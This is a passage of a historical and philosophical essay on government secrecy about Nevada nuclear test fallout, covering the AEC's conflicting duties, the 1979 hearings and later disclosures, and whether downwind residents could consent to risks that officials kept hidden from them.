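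Libby thought the difference mattered little for health. For the total amount of strontium-90 this was reasonable, because it loses only about 5 per cent of its radioactivity in two years and 15 per cent in seven. But when fallout spends less time in the stratosphere, more of it comes down each year, and shorter-lived substances are still radioactive when they arrive. Libby had recently blamed Soviet tests for high fallout in a speech, and Anderson wanted to know why he had left out Loper's figures.

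The committee was a much weaker check on the tests themselves, because its leading members wanted them. Representative Chet Holifield, who ran the fallout hearings, accused the AEC in 1957 of "playing down" the danger. By 1959 he agreed with the agency about current fallout levels and thought Soviet propaganda had exaggerated people's fears. Anderson argued in 1962 for more tests in the atmosphere.

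### The Federal Radiation Council

A few days after Anderson released the letters, a committee advising the Public Health Service recommended giving the Service "ultimate authority" over radiation safety. It called the AEC's combination of promotion and regulation "unwise", although it was writing about peaceful uses, not fallout. The Bureau of the Budget, which reviewed the question for President Eisenhower, took the conflict over weapons testing seriously. But it worried that giving the Service this authority would make the whole future of radiation depend on officials whose main mission was public health.

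As a compromise, Eisenhower (1959) created a Federal Radiation Council in *Executive Order 10831* to advise him on protection standards. Its members were the AEC chairman and the secretaries of defense, commerce, and health, education and welfare. Congress soon put the council into law and added the secretary of labor. The council had no power to bind other agencies, and in early 1960 its permanent staff was one person. The health department, which included the Public Health Service, took over interpreting and announcing fallout readings. John McCone, the AEC's chairman, told his staff that none of this would affect what the agency was doing.

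The new arrangement had its first real trial when the Soviet Union resumed atmospheric testing in 1961 and the United States followed in 1962. Mazuzan and Walker conclude that the arrangement brought "no substantive changes" in federal policy. The Public Health Service and the council assured people, much as the AEC had, that existing radiation levels were not a major threat. They may have been sincere, since many independent scientists agreed.

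However, the public did get better information. In June 1962 the council published the first official estimate of how many people fallout from past tests would harm. It attributed about 40 of the country's 1.7 million annual deaths to fallout, and 110 serious birth defects over thirty years. The Public Health Service had five stations checking milk for iodine-131 in 1957 and sixty by September 1961. That autumn its readings showed that infants in Des Moines and Minneapolis had received 88 per cent of the council's annual guide for iodine. In May 1962 the Service's advisers sent the Surgeon General a list of precautions for cases of high contamination. The Service hurried to publish it after a trade union spokesman claimed the administration was suppressing it. The list included powdered milk for young children and stored feed for cows, the advice the AEC had left out of its booklets.

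After three small Nevada tests in July 1962, radioactive iodine in Utah milk rose on some days to many times the Federal Radiation Council's guide. State officials persuaded a reluctant dairy industry to turn the most contaminated milk into cheese and butter and to keep cows off the pasture. The Public Health Service praised the officials and argued that the guides should apply to fallout. The AEC disagreed, partly because it feared for its testing programme, and the council largely sided with the AEC. Anthony Celebrezze, who chaired the council and oversaw the Service as health secretary, called the precautions "premature".

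There was a medical case for waiting. The Federal Radiation Council thought the risk from exposures near its guides was so small that precautions might do more harm than good, and the Public Health Service's advisers had warned that frightened people might stop drinking milk. But the council's staff also considered a guide for iodine from fallout that was ten times higher, partly because it would be less likely to interfere with weapons testing. The AEC rejected even this as too inflexible. The council's *Radiation Protection Guidance for Federal Agencies* had admitted in 1960 that setting standards means judging how much danger to health society will accept, and the AEC, which ran the tests, had a seat on the council that made this judgement.

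### Where weapons safety went in 1974

Congress broke up the AEC after years of criticism, much of it about reactors. President Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974, and two new agencies opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing and regulation of civilian nuclear power. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over most of the AEC's other work and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

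The *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, the reform most often cited as the remedy for the AEC's conflict of interest, left that conflict in place for nuclear testing. It moved the AEC's Division of Military Application to the new Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received authority over a short list of ERDA facilities, mainly demonstration reactors and stores for high-level waste, but not over bomb tests. The Act also stated that the NRC's research powers did not limit ERDA's control over the safety of its own activities. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had earlier inherited the AEC's power to set general standards for radiation in the environment, so the weapons programme did face some outside rules. But the people who ran the bomb tests, which were by then underground, still ran their own safety programme.

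### Six explanations compared

Officials had several other possible reasons for secrecy. Each would lead one to expect somewhat different behaviour.

| Main cause | Whom officials would warn | What they would release |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict between testing and health | People whose alarm could not threaten the tests | Mostly good news, with bad news coming from other agencies |
| Cold War urgency | Anyone, if the tests stayed on schedule | More when testing stopped |
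| Military secrecy | People with security clearances | Health findings, with the bomb data removed |
| Scientific uncertainty | Anyone who might be at risk, with caveats | Neither good nor bad news until they had checked it |
| Fear of panic | Small groups in private, and local doctors | Little to the general public |
| Fear of lawsuits | People able to sue | Nothing that could serve as evidence |

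Military secrecy explains why the AEC hid bomb designs and some test dates, but not much else. The agency gave daily fallout forecasts to a film industry official who was not one of the scientists with clearances. When McCone ordered a review of secret fallout papers in 1959, the AEC released, in whole or in part, everything it judged it could. It even published the fission yields of American, British and Soviet tests, which are closer to weapons information than measurements of radioactivity in milk are.

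Scientific uncertainty was real, especially about iodine, but officials used it selectively. In *Statement by the President Concerning Disclosure of Information on Fallout* (1959), Eisenhower denied that anyone had suppressed information. He said Loper's report had been classified to protect operational techniques, and that the Defense Department had wanted its findings held back until experts evaluated them further. Waiting for further evaluation would have been reasonable if officials had also waited before reassuring the public, but in 1951 the AEC ruled out any harm from the radioactive snow in Rochester while it was still investigating.

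Cold War urgency explains why the tests went on despite the fallout, but people who wanted the tests could still favour candour, as the AEC's biology advisers did in 1954. In 1962, in the middle of a test series, the government published its estimate of deaths, and the series continued. Officials also did not become fully open when testing paused. In February 1961, more than two years into a moratorium, Charles Dunham, who ran the AEC's biology division, told President Kennedy in a briefing that if testing had continued at the 1958 rate, "civilized man would have been in trouble". According to Mazuzan and Walker, no AEC spokesman ever said so publicly.

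Fear of panic fits both the AEC's public silence and its private warnings to film manufacturers, and an AEC committee recorded that fear in 1954. But fear of panic does not explain why the agency failed to brief doctors and health officials, who could have kept people calm. The fear also seems to have been exaggerated, at least by 1962, when Utah grocers reported normal milk sales while the state was diverting contaminated milk.

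Fear of lawsuits was plainly the main motive in the 1947 memos on human experiments, and it helps explain why Kodak got an answer. It's a weaker explanation for reassurances to the whole country about strontium-90, since hardly anyone could have proved in court that it had injured them.

The best evidence for the conflict of interest comes from disputes inside the government over the same data. In 1963 Gordon Dunning, whose division handled operational safety, opposed publishing Harold Knapp's study of iodine in milk. He raised scientific objections but also argued that the AEC could not refute accusations about Nevada while sponsoring a report that speculated about radiation hazards there. Dunham, whose division studied health, wanted to publish the report along with its reviewers' criticisms. However, the only one of the five reviewers who voted against publication came from the Public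 Health Service, and two of the four who voted for it worked at AEC laboratories.

Other parts of the government kept secrets too. Strauss wanted to publish the AEC's report on fallout from hydrogen bombs before February 1955, when it was released, but Secretary of State John Foster Dulles and other officials delayed it. Later, the National Cancer Institute, which did not test weapons, took fourteen years to release its iodine study.

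The explanations also depend on one another. Officials feared panic and lawsuits largely because either could have stopped the tests, and they cared so much about the tests because of the Cold War. The conflict of interest mattered because it put people with those fears in charge of the monitors, the measurements and the press releases.

### What a separate regulator could have prevented

A regulator like the council of 1959 would probably have prevented very little of the secrecy in the early 1950s, because it would have had no monitors of its own and its members would have included the AEC and the Defense Department.

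A stronger regulator would have needed its own instruments, access to secret readings and the right to publish without the AEC's permission. Even with these, it could not have released bomb designs, overruled the State Department or explained the danger of iodine in 1951, before most scientists recognised it. It might also have reassured the public much as the AEC did, which the Public Health Service did ten years later. On this evidence, a stronger regulator would probably have prevented well under half of the secrecy.

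But splitting the mandate could have prevented some of the most harmful secrecy. A monitor with authority to warn St. George directly could have done so when his meter went off the scale, perhaps 45 minutes before the announcement. A health agency with no nuclear tests to defend would have had less reason to avoid testing milk. By the mid-1950s, when evidence about iodine was accumulating, milk tests could have given parents information to act on, as tests in Utah did in 1962.

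All this would have taken money. In 1959 the AEC was spending about $18 million a year on research into radiation standards and protection, while the proposed budget for the Public Health Service's radiation programmes was $1.4 million. Holifield, who had supported giving the Service the leading role, warned that year that Congress was much more willing to fund defence than civilian agencies.

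## How did the records become public?

For more than fifteen years after the last atmospheric test in Nevada, most of the AEC's papers on fallout stayed in government files. In the winter of 1978–79, a newspaper, a state governor and a Washington law firm asked for them. Some officials were glad to help, but nobody outside the government had a list of the records, and senior officials did not always know what their own departments held.

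### Soldiers, a governor and a newspaper

The first pressure came from soldiers. In mid-1977 leukaemia began to seem unusually common among the men who had taken part in Smoky, a Nevada test of August 1957. According to a later account by the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Center for Disease Control was studying the Smoky veterans by December 1977. In 1978 the agency, which held the Pentagon's main collection of test records, began listing everyone from the armed forces who had attended a test and working out their doses. In May 1978 the White House told the Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW) to coordinate the government's work on radiation of every kind, from bomb tests to dental X-rays.

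The Independent's *Expendable Americans* reports that the turning point came in 1978, when President Carter ordered the AEC's operational records opened. If he gave such an order that year, it had limited effect, because Utah's governor was still asking for files in January 1979.

The governor, Scott Matheson, had already asked Carter for a new examination of the health studies. On 2 January 1979 he asked the energy secretary, James Schlesinger, for help and sent a similar request to the Defense Department (Matheson, 1979, *Radiation Fallout and Public Health in Utah*). Meanwhile residents were filing claims for cancer and other illnesses. By that summer they were asking for more than $2 billion, according to *Downwind Deals* (Stranahan, 1983).

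The Washington Post used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, to ask for Edward Weiss's unpublished 1965 report on leukaemia in south-western Utah. Officials at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare were reportedly "horrified" to learn from the request that the report existed. The request led Joseph Califano, the department's secretary, to order a search for similar studies on 5 January, three days before the Post published its story.

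The article led to more requests. On 16 January a law firm attached a copy to its own *Freedom of Information Request* (1979), which asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for Weiss's report and anything else on bomb tests and cancer. The Post had also learned of an unfinished federal study of thyroid cancer in Utah. Dan Hoffman, who had gathered the data, told the newspaper that the Environmental Protection Agency had lost interest after 1971. Nobody had written a final report, so a request under the Act could not have produced one.

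New research added to the existing pressure. In February 1979 Joseph Lyon and his colleagues published their finding of excess childhood leukaemia in southern Utah. *Damned Stupid Old Guinea Pigs* (Good, 2016) reports that they had unknowingly repeated Weiss's work. Similar results from two separate groups are useful evidence, but if Lyon's team had known of Weiss's results, they could have started from them and asked a harder question, such as what doses the children had received.

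### What it took to get the files

In a memo of 11 January, *Collection of Information Relevant to Public Health Effects in Utah*, Matheson also made every department head responsible for a complete search of the state's files. He told Califano that he intended to publish what he found. Stranahan reports that Matheson released 11 pounds of secret federal documents.

The Energy Department was slower. On 2 February the Utah Governor's Office asked in *Request for Fallout Related Information* (1979) whether and when it could expect an answer to Matheson's letter. His staff addressed this inquiry about health records to Major General Joseph Bratton, the department's Director of Military Applications, who worked in the part of the government that made bombs. The department replied on 26 February that HEW had the lead and that Energy Department staff were in touch with the project.

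The Defense Nuclear Agency gave a fuller answer in April, with a list of documents. It could release most of the Pentagon's own papers, but only the Energy Department could declassify those the AEC had written. The agency also had to copy documents its researchers were using, and it warned that a large search might need a special budget. It doubted it could sensibly meet Matheson's request for everything about how radiation affects living things. Reasonable constraints like these can keep a file closed for months after officials have agreed to open it.

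In response to Matheson's requests, the Energy Department eventually agreed to declassify its information on the effects of fallout and put the records in a new, permanent centre in Las Vegas. The centre opened to the public in July 1981.

### The hearings of 1979

The House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations held four hearings in 1979. The first was a joint session with two Senate bodies in Salt Lake City on 19 April. *Health effects of low-level radiation* (1979) is the record of that session. The others took place in Las Vegas on 23 April and in Washington on 24 May and 1 August. Their transcripts are in the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Low-level radiation effects on health* (1979).

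Senator Edward Kennedy, who led the Senate's health subcommittee, came to Salt Lake City with papers that the Energy Department had given his staff the week before. Officials had just declassified many of them at his request. In *Documents to Be Released at Senate Health Subcommittee Hearing*, Kennedy called the papers "the tip of the iceberg" and asked the Energy and Defense departments to follow the example of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare.

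Kennedy (1979), in *Opening Statement of Senator Edward M. Kennedy*, told the hearing that for over twenty years the government had put the people of Utah at risk "without their consent, without their knowledge" and without proper precautions, though Nevada's atmospheric tests had lasted less than twelve years. He wanted the departments to publish all their records, scientists to complete the health studies, and the government to examine its liability in public. He also connected the hearing to the accident three weeks earlier at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, asking how many Americans still believed official assurances about radiation.

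Matheson told Congress that the government had lost its perspective on public health in the name of national security. John Bulloch, a rancher, testified that he had lost 2,200 sheep. The only warning he and the other ranchers got had come from a few soldiers in a jeep, who told them they were in a "hot spot". Good adds that the AEC did not disclose that it had measured radiation on the sheep 25 days after the Harry test. By the decay rule given earlier, fallout radiation after 25 days would be only about a fiftieth of its level after one day.

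Mahlon Gates, who managed the Energy Department's Nevada office, testified that the 1953 tests had released 252 kilotons of fission products. The figure he gave the public was correct as a measure of the explosions' energy, but his wording made it easy to mistake for a weight. Cibola Citizen's *Requiem for RECA*, a newspaper series on compensation for fallout, later made that mistake and converted the figure into more than 555 million pounds of fallout. At two ounces of fission products per kiloton, the tests would have produced about 32 pounds, though these stuck to a far greater weight of dust.

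### The Forgotten Guinea Pigs

On 7 August 1980 the subcommittee released its findings as the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *The forgotten guinea pigs* (1980), a report of 42 pages. Its chairman, Bob Eckhardt, set out the main conclusions in a letter at the front:

- The government had known that fallout endangered the health of people downwind and had failed to protect them adequately.
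- It should at least have told them the exact time and place of each test and what precautions to take.
- It had suppressed and disregarded evidence that fallout had killed the sheep, so the ranchers remained uncompensated.
- The AEC's conflicting duties had tilted its decisions towards testing, and the agencies that succeeded it still controlled most research on radiation and health.
- The government should compensate the victims properly and promptly.

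Eckhardt wrote that without a warning, residents "merely became guinea pigs in a deadly experiment". The AEC's internal papers support the finding on warnings more strongly for the early tests than for the later ones. The AEC set off the first Nevada bomb without telling local people it was coming. By 1955 it planned to announce tests in advance, but still without useful advice on precautions.

The medical findings are less certain. Besides the leukaemia Weiss had reported, the subcommittee listed later "hot spots" in Arizona, Utah and Nevada, a doubling of thyroiditis (inflammation of the thyroid) in Utah between 1948 and 1962, and a fourfold increase in thyroid cancer. Anyone who examines many counties over many periods will find some clusters by chance. Recorded disease can also increase because doctors are looking harder for it. These findings justified more research but could not establish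 how many people fallout had harmed.

The report also overstates its case in an often-quoted line, which says the "greatest irony" of the tests is that the only victims of American nuclear arms since the war were Americans. The crew of the *Lucky Dragon* and the people of the Marshall Islands were victims too.

### A confidential report on the same question

By the time Eckhardt's subcommittee reported, the Carter administration had reached its own conclusion and had tried to keep it private. In July 1979 Carter had set up a task force of several departments, chaired by deputy attorney general William Schaffer, to consider compensation. In January 1980 its members agreed unanimously that fallout had "in all probability" caused a small number of deaths or illnesses, and that the government should accept responsibility for them. They advised against fighting the claims in court, partly because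 a defeat could set a precedent for other cases involving radiation and toxic substances.

Stranahan reports that the White House ordered the 57-page report kept confidential. Someone leaked it within two days, but the government never officially published it. Schaffer later said the White House had worried about the cost and about future claims, since fallout had spread across the whole country. These are serious objections to a compensation scheme but weak reasons for hiding the advice, because by 1980 publishing the report could not have revealed a bomb design or disrupted an atmospheric test.

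The government went to court instead, where Schaffer supervised its defence for the first year. It spent $6.6 million reconstructing fallout levels to support its argument, in effect a reply to the subcommittee, that residents' doses had been too low to hurt them. In 2005 a National Research Council committee came closer to the government's position, concluding that in most cases fallout was unlikely to have been a substantial cause of a person's cancer. This is consistent with the task force's findings, because fallout could have caused a small number of cancers without being the likely cause of any particular one.

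### Markey and the human experiments

In 1984 Richard Ottinger, who chaired another House subcommittee, asked the Energy Department for a list of radiation experiments on people. The department first sent short fact sheets. Ottinger and his successor, Edward Markey, kept asking for more until March 1986, and some of the replies disclosed experiments missing from the original list. Markey published his staff's findings that October. The House Subcommittee on Energy Conservation and Power's *Markey Releases Report on Three Decades of Radiation Experiments on U.S. Citizens* (1986) described 31 experiments on about 695 people.

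Two of the experiments are directly relevant to fallout. Between 1961 and 1963, researchers in Chicago had 102 people swallow real fallout from Nevada, simulated fallout or radioactive solutions, to see how much their bodies absorbed. In Idaho, scientists released radioactive iodine over pasture, and seven people drank milk from cows that had grazed there. The staff also reported that doctors did not tell the surviving plutonium patients about their injections until 1974, at least 27 years later.

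The government also still feared lawsuits. In 1976 it dropped a plan to check the health of prisoners whose testes researchers had X-rayed. The U.S. Attorney in Portland had asked it to drop the plan after several of the men sued.

In October, Markey's staff wrote that subjects had willingly taken part in "some cases". They changed this to "many cases" in the official version printed in November, the House Subcommittee on Energy Conservation and Power's *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs* (1986). The change makes the experiments look less uniformly coercive, though willing subjects were not necessarily informed.

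The press covered the report immediately, and the Los Angeles Times' *Radiation Exposure Tests Used Humans* described a review of thousands of pages of documents. But in February 1987, according to the International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW, 2023), the Energy Department rejected the report's conclusions and its call for compensation. The department also opposed the proposed follow-up studies, saying there was no scientific reason for them.

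The department changed course almost seven years later, and only after a newspaper series had named the plutonium patients. In December 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary began releasing formerly secret records and promised more within six months. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Energy Dept. releases formerly secret records* reports that she called the experiments of the 1940s and 1950s "appalling". She hoped that openness would reveal the effects of the Cold War on health and the environment. She also hoped it would improve the low credibility of her agency, whose predecessor, the AEC, had kept reports secret in 1947 to protect its reputation.

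O'Leary's programme was one of several sources of news that winter. Time's *fallout from nasty secrets* described a congressional report on a 1950 test in which scientists at Los Alamos blew up radioactive material with ordinary explosives, and some of it drifted over populated areas at least 70 miles away. ACHRE's staff were soon also searching the archives systematically.

### The iodine study

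The most important information about fallout was still missing. In 1983 Congress had ordered the National Cancer Institute to estimate iodine-131 doses, but the institute released its first results only in August 1997. Wald reported that these results suggested the tests had probably caused 10,000 to 75,000 extra thyroid cancers. The institute's full range, given earlier, overlaps with this one but allows for much more uncertainty.

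A subcommittee of the Senate Appropriations Committee questioned the institute on 1 October. The transcript lists the institute's director, Richard Klausner, as the first witness, with the study's two leading scientists available to answer questions. Klausner told the senators that studies of patients who had received iodine-131 had not yet produced conclusive evidence about thyroid cancer. That justified caution about the number of cancers, but it was a poor reason to withhold the doses, which do not depend on that evidence.

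Congressional investigators later criticised the institute more severely. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a disarmament group, published a summary of their findings with a commentary by someone who had been exposed to fallout. The investigators found that researchers had substantially delayed the report despite having data showing that many children had received much higher doses than previously believed. The institute had also failed to involve the public or answer other officials' requests properly, and the health department had barely supervised the work. The investigators thought the published report still did not meaningfully inform people about the effects of fallout.

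Estimating doses across the whole country from sparse readings was hard, and a hasty map could have needlessly frightened some people or falsely reassured others. The institute could still have published preliminary estimates of children's doses with a clear warning about their uncertainty. The investigators blamed the delay on mismanagement, not an effort to protect weapons tests, but its effect was much the same for people who had drunk contaminated milk as children.

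Some records are still closed. In their introduction to a survey of testing around the world, Makhijani and Ruff (2024) complain that much relevant data "continues to be kept secret", though they do not single out the United States. In January 2026 AFP covered a new international report on the harm from tests, which drew attention to communities that still lack basic information about the risk. The report compiled evidence but did not open any government's files.

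### How late the information came

The table shows the delay for particular documents, measured from the heaviest fallout in St. George, on 19 May 1953, or, for the film industry, from the radioactive snow in Rochester in early 1951.

| Document | Written or ordered | Widely known | Years since exposure | Years since writing or order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss's leukaemia report | September 1965 | January 1979 | 26 | 13 |
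| AEC summary of its dealings with film makers | January 1952 | September 1997 | 47 | 46 |
| National Cancer Institute's iodine study | 1983 | August 1997 | 44 | 14 |

Secrecy explains only part of this delay. The film industry papers were declassified in the 1980s, years before they became national news.

Of the delayed records, the film summary would have been the most useful if people had seen it promptly, because testing in Nevada would continue for more than ten years. A dairy farmer who read in 1952 that the AEC was helping Kodak avoid fallout could have asked for the same help. By 1997, the iodine from those tests had long since decayed, and the children who drank the milk were middle-aged.

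In 1962 Arthur Wolff of the Public Health Service acknowledged that iodine levels in milk around Cedar City in May 1953 must have been comparable to those after the Windscale fire. Good quotes him as admitting that "no one was looking at the internal exposure picture then". By the time of Wolff's acknowledgment, the radioactive iodine had long since decayed and could no longer be measured.

Publishing Weiss's report in 1965 could have led to further studies more than a decade earlier, and families could have used it when deciding whether to make a claim. It could not have reduced anyone's exposure, because Weiss finished it after atmospheric testing had ended. The delay made the families' claims harder to win. Dale Haralson, a lawyer for the residents, complained that the government had persuaded people they were safe and was now trying to bar their claims because they had believed it. By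 the time compensation came in 1990, many of the people it was meant for had died.

The iodine study came too late to prevent any doses, but it was still of some use in 1997 because most of the thyroid cancers had probably not yet occurred. People who knew their likely dose could tell a doctor. The medical benefit was probably modest, since the Institute of Medicine's experts advised against routine screening for thyroid cancer. The information mattered more to people who wanted to understand their own illness or a relative's.

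Mildred Bowler's husband Lewis, a rancher in Veyo, Utah, had worn a film badge at the government's request, and the AEC had tested milk from the family's cows. Lewis died of melanoma, a skin cancer, in 1967. Mildred first heard figures for his radiation dose in November 1982, when a federal scientist testified in the *Allen* trial that he had received about 4.5 rad to his whole body and 31 rad to his skin. The government had calculated these estimates almost thirty years after the exposure. Arthur Bruhn, who taught geology at Dixie College in St. George and took his students to watch the explosions, had also worn a badge. He died of leukaemia in 1964 without ever being told what his badge had recorded.

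## Can there be consent when the risk-imposer controls the information?

Arthur Bruhn, the geology teacher in St. George, presumably knew that the tests released radiation, and nobody forced him to watch them. It would still be strange to say that he consented to his dose, because the people who could have told him its size did not. People cannot consent to a danger that those imposing the risk know about and conceal. But governments impose many risks without everyone's consent, and some of those risks are justified, so the lack of consent does not settle whether the tests were wrong, or whether the secrecy was.

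### What consent would have required

Ruth Faden, who later chaired ACHRE, and the philosopher Tom Beauchamp wrote the standard modern account of informed consent, *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). It sets three conditions for an autonomous action: the person acts intentionally, understands what they are doing, and is not under someone else's control. Informed consent is an autonomous act of authorisation. According to Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in *Informed Consent*, going along with a proposal is not enough. The understanding and the freedom from control need only be substantial, since nobody could meet a standard of complete understanding.

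They separate this from a second, weaker sense, in which consent is whatever approval satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on a form. Many doctors seem to have meant something weaker still. In a 1982 survey of American physicians, only 26 per cent said that informed consent had anything to do with a patient giving permission. Most apparently thought it meant explaining the treatment. On that view, an honest booklet in every post office would have obtained the consent of southern Utah, even though it would only have told residents what was about to happen to them without asking their permission.

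The AEC did not ask residents to authorise the tests, so they did not consent to them, whatever they knew. Secrecy instead undermined the decisions that were theirs to make: whether to go indoors, what to feed a child, whether to move away, how to vote and whether to sue.

### Silence, selective truth, reassurance and falsehood

*Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation* (Bromwich and Millum, 2013) gives the example of a researcher testing a drug that has four risks, A, B, C and D. In one version, she knows only about A and B. She tells a volunteer about both, adds that there may be others, and he agrees to take part. In another version, she also knows about C but does not mention it. The volunteer hears and understands the same things in both versions, yet his consent seems valid only in the first.

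He understands the same facts in both cases, so his understanding cannot explain the difference. Bromwich and Millum argue instead that the researcher who hides C has taken over part of his decision by choosing which facts he can consider. Deliberate silence therefore defeats voluntariness as well as disclosure, even without a threat. This is so even if the researcher means no harm, as long as she knows the fact, has reason to think it matters to him, and withholds it.

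They call this "fraudulent disclosure". Strictly, the term does not fit the AEC, because it applies only when someone is asking for permission, but the reasoning still applies. A mother has the authority to decide whether to pour her daughter a glass of milk, and an official who withholds what he knows about the milk has taken over part of that decision too.

The example also separates the early tests from the later ones. In 1951 iodine in milk was like risk D, which hardly anyone had recognised. If the AEC had told a resident everything it knew and asked for permission, the resident could have given valid consent despite the gap in the AEC's knowledge. By 1957 iodine was more like risk C, since the contractor's manual for test site workers discussed it. However, Bromwich and Millum's researcher is a single person, while the AEC employed thousands, and the people who wrote the booklets may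 not have known what the people who wrote the manual knew. Bromwich and Millum cover that situation with a separate professional duty to know what others in one's field know. A researcher who breaks this duty through carelessness wrongs the volunteer but gains no control over him, whereas one who deliberately avoids learning a fact that would matter to the volunteer does gain control and breaks both duties. Officials' ignorance was deliberate in this way if they decided not to test milk because the results might alarm people, as the trial in *Allen* found.

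Selective truth mainly harms understanding. Someone who has read several accurate facts is likely to think they have the whole picture, while people who have been told nothing at least know they are uninformed. The 1955 booklet's comparison of the yearly limits for residents and workers was accurate, but it would have left most readers believing they had four times the protection during a test series. Such disclosure can look complete, which makes the failure hard to notice.

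A reassurance gives people a conclusion in place of the facts. Faden and Beauchamp distinguish persuasion, which appeals to reasons, from manipulation, which can work by altering the information a person has. "There is no danger" gives a listener no reasons to weigh, so believing it depends entirely on trust in the speaker. That is often harmless, and patients rely on such statements every day. A reassurance becomes manipulation when the speaker knows the facts do not support it, or would have given it whatever the facts were. Reassurance also takes away the listener's motive for asking questions.

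An outright falsehood defeats disclosure, understanding and voluntariness together. Sissela Bok, whose *Lying* (1978) and *Secrets* (1982) are standard works, judges lying more severely than secrecy. She defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to deceive. In a passage quoted in Lee's *Bok*, she writes that every lie needs a justification, while some secrets need none. Her reason, as Fullinwider's *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life* explains, is that a liar is a free rider who needs other people to keep telling the truth so that listeners will believe the lie. The AEC depended on trust in the same way, since its blast warnings could protect people only if they believed them. By Bok's definition, an official who sincerely believed that fallout was harmless was not lying when he said so, but he may still have broken the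 duty to know.

In another passage that Lee quotes, Bok calls deceit and violence "the two forms of deliberate assault on human beings" and says that both can make people act against their will. The comparison is fairly exact for a parent who would have thrown the milk away had she known, even if it sounds extreme.

### One family's choice

Suppose a two-year-old girl drinks milk from a neighbour's cow, and a cloud has passed over and left dust on the family car. The pasture has received either heavy fallout or almost none. If the fallout was heavy and she keeps drinking the milk, her thyroid will receive 100 rad. Assuming that risk is proportional to dose, the figure given earlier for a girl in Salt Lake City implies that 100 rad would add about 35 in 1,000 to her lifetime chance of thyroid cancer. Drinking canned milk for eight weeks would avoid nearly all of that added risk. But canned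 milk is a nuisance and costs more, so her parents will switch only to remove a risk of at least 1 in 1,000.

Judging by the dust alone, they put the chance of heavy fallout at one in five. If they know that milk can carry fallout, they estimate the risk at 0.2 × 35 in 1,000, or 7 in 1,000, and they switch.

Now a radio announcer tells them there is no danger. They trust the agency behind the announcement, and think it would say this in 95 per cent of safe cases but only 5 per cent of dangerous ones. Their new estimate of the chance of heavy fallout is

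(0.2 × 0.05) ÷ (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.013

which brings the risk they see down to about 0.5 in 1,000, and they leave the milk alone. If the agency would actually have said the same thing 95 per cent of the time in dangerous cases as well, the announcement told them nothing and they should have stayed at 7 in 1,000.

| What the parents hear | Chance they give to heavy fallout | Extra cancer risk they see in the milk | Do they switch? |
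|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and they do not know that milk can carry fallout | 20% | None | No |
| Nothing about this test, but they know about milk | 20% | 7 in 1,000 | Yes |
| "There is no danger" | 1.3% | 0.5 in 1,000 | No |
| A false statement that the milk is clean | 20% | None | No |
| The pasture has heavy fallout | 100% | 35 in 1,000 | Yes |
| The same, but iodine may do much less harm than X-rays | 100% | 5 in 1,000 | Yes |

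For parents who already know about milk, a reassurance they trust is worse than silence. The risk of 35 in 1,000 is based on the assumption that a rad from iodine does about two-thirds of the harm of a rad from X-rays. In the last row, it does only a tenth, which cuts the risk to 35 × 0.1 ÷ 0.67, or about 5 in 1,000. The parents still switch at that risk, so scientific doubt about how much harm iodine does would not have made the warning useless to them.

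Another couple might want to avoid only risks above 10 in 1,000, perhaps because most people survive thyroid cancer or because money is short. They would switch in one row of the table, and that would be a reasonable choice. An official cannot work out the right choice for a family, because it depends on how that family feels about the risk and the cost.

Staying indoors is an easier precaution but achieves less. If fallout arrives four hours after a shot and gives 0.35 r an hour, then by the decay rule the girl would receive about 1.2 r playing outside for the next six hours, and about 0.6 r in a wooden house that blocks half the gamma rays. Parents who have heard only about radiation from outside the body would bring her in, sparing her 0.6 r, and might then give her some milk. Whole-body and thyroid doses are not directly comparable, but accurate, incomplete information would have led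 these parents to guard against what is probably the smaller danger.

The word "risk" is a further problem because it has several technical meanings, including the probability of an unwanted event and the number of such events to expect on average (Hansson 2004, *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*). An official thinking about one child can sincerely call a chance of 1 in 1,000 small, but at that rate a health officer responsible for 20,000 children would expect 20 cases.

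### Consent by staying

Douglas MacLean and other philosophers of risk have asked whether indirect consent could justify dangers that a central authority imposes on many people. The oldest proposed form is tacit consent. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that anyone who lives in a country, or merely travels on its roads, tacitly agrees to obey its laws. By the same reasoning, a family that stayed in St. George after the first tests would have agreed to the fallout.

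In 1748 David Hume answered the general argument that people consent to a government's rule by staying in its territory. He wrote that one might as well say a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule by not jumping into the sea. A rancher near the test site could leave more easily than the man on the ship, but only by giving up his land and probably much of his herd.

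Silence can express consent in the right setting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives the example of a patient who does not object when a nurse approaches with a syringe. Her silence counts as consent because she can see the syringe, knows that silence conventionally means yes, and can expect the nurse to stop if she says no. None of this was true downwind of the test site. No convention made staying at home a sign of agreement to fallout, and a family's protest would not have stopped a test.

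Secrecy removes what little is left of the argument that staying implied consent. Families who stayed through years of flashes and occasional broken windows may have shown that they would put up with both, but their staying shows nothing about their attitude to a thyroid dose that nobody had mentioned to them.

### What people would have agreed to

When an unconscious patient needs emergency surgery, doctors operate and say they presume consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this could mean that the patient has presumably agreed, which is usually a fiction, or that she would have agreed if she had been able to decide, which is called hypothetical consent. The second claim is often reasonable, since most people want to live and nobody can ask her.

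An official could similarly argue that the people of Utah would have accepted the tests had they known everything. Many of them may well have, since it was the height of the Cold War and even Hermann Muller, who understood the genetic damage better than almost anyone, supported testing. But hypothetical consent is a substitute for asking someone who can't answer, such as an unconscious patient. It loses its force here because officials could have asked the residents and chose not to. If the AEC was confident that informed residents would agree, it had less reason to keep them uninformed. It could have expected most to agree and a frightened minority to make trouble, but then it expected some residents to object.

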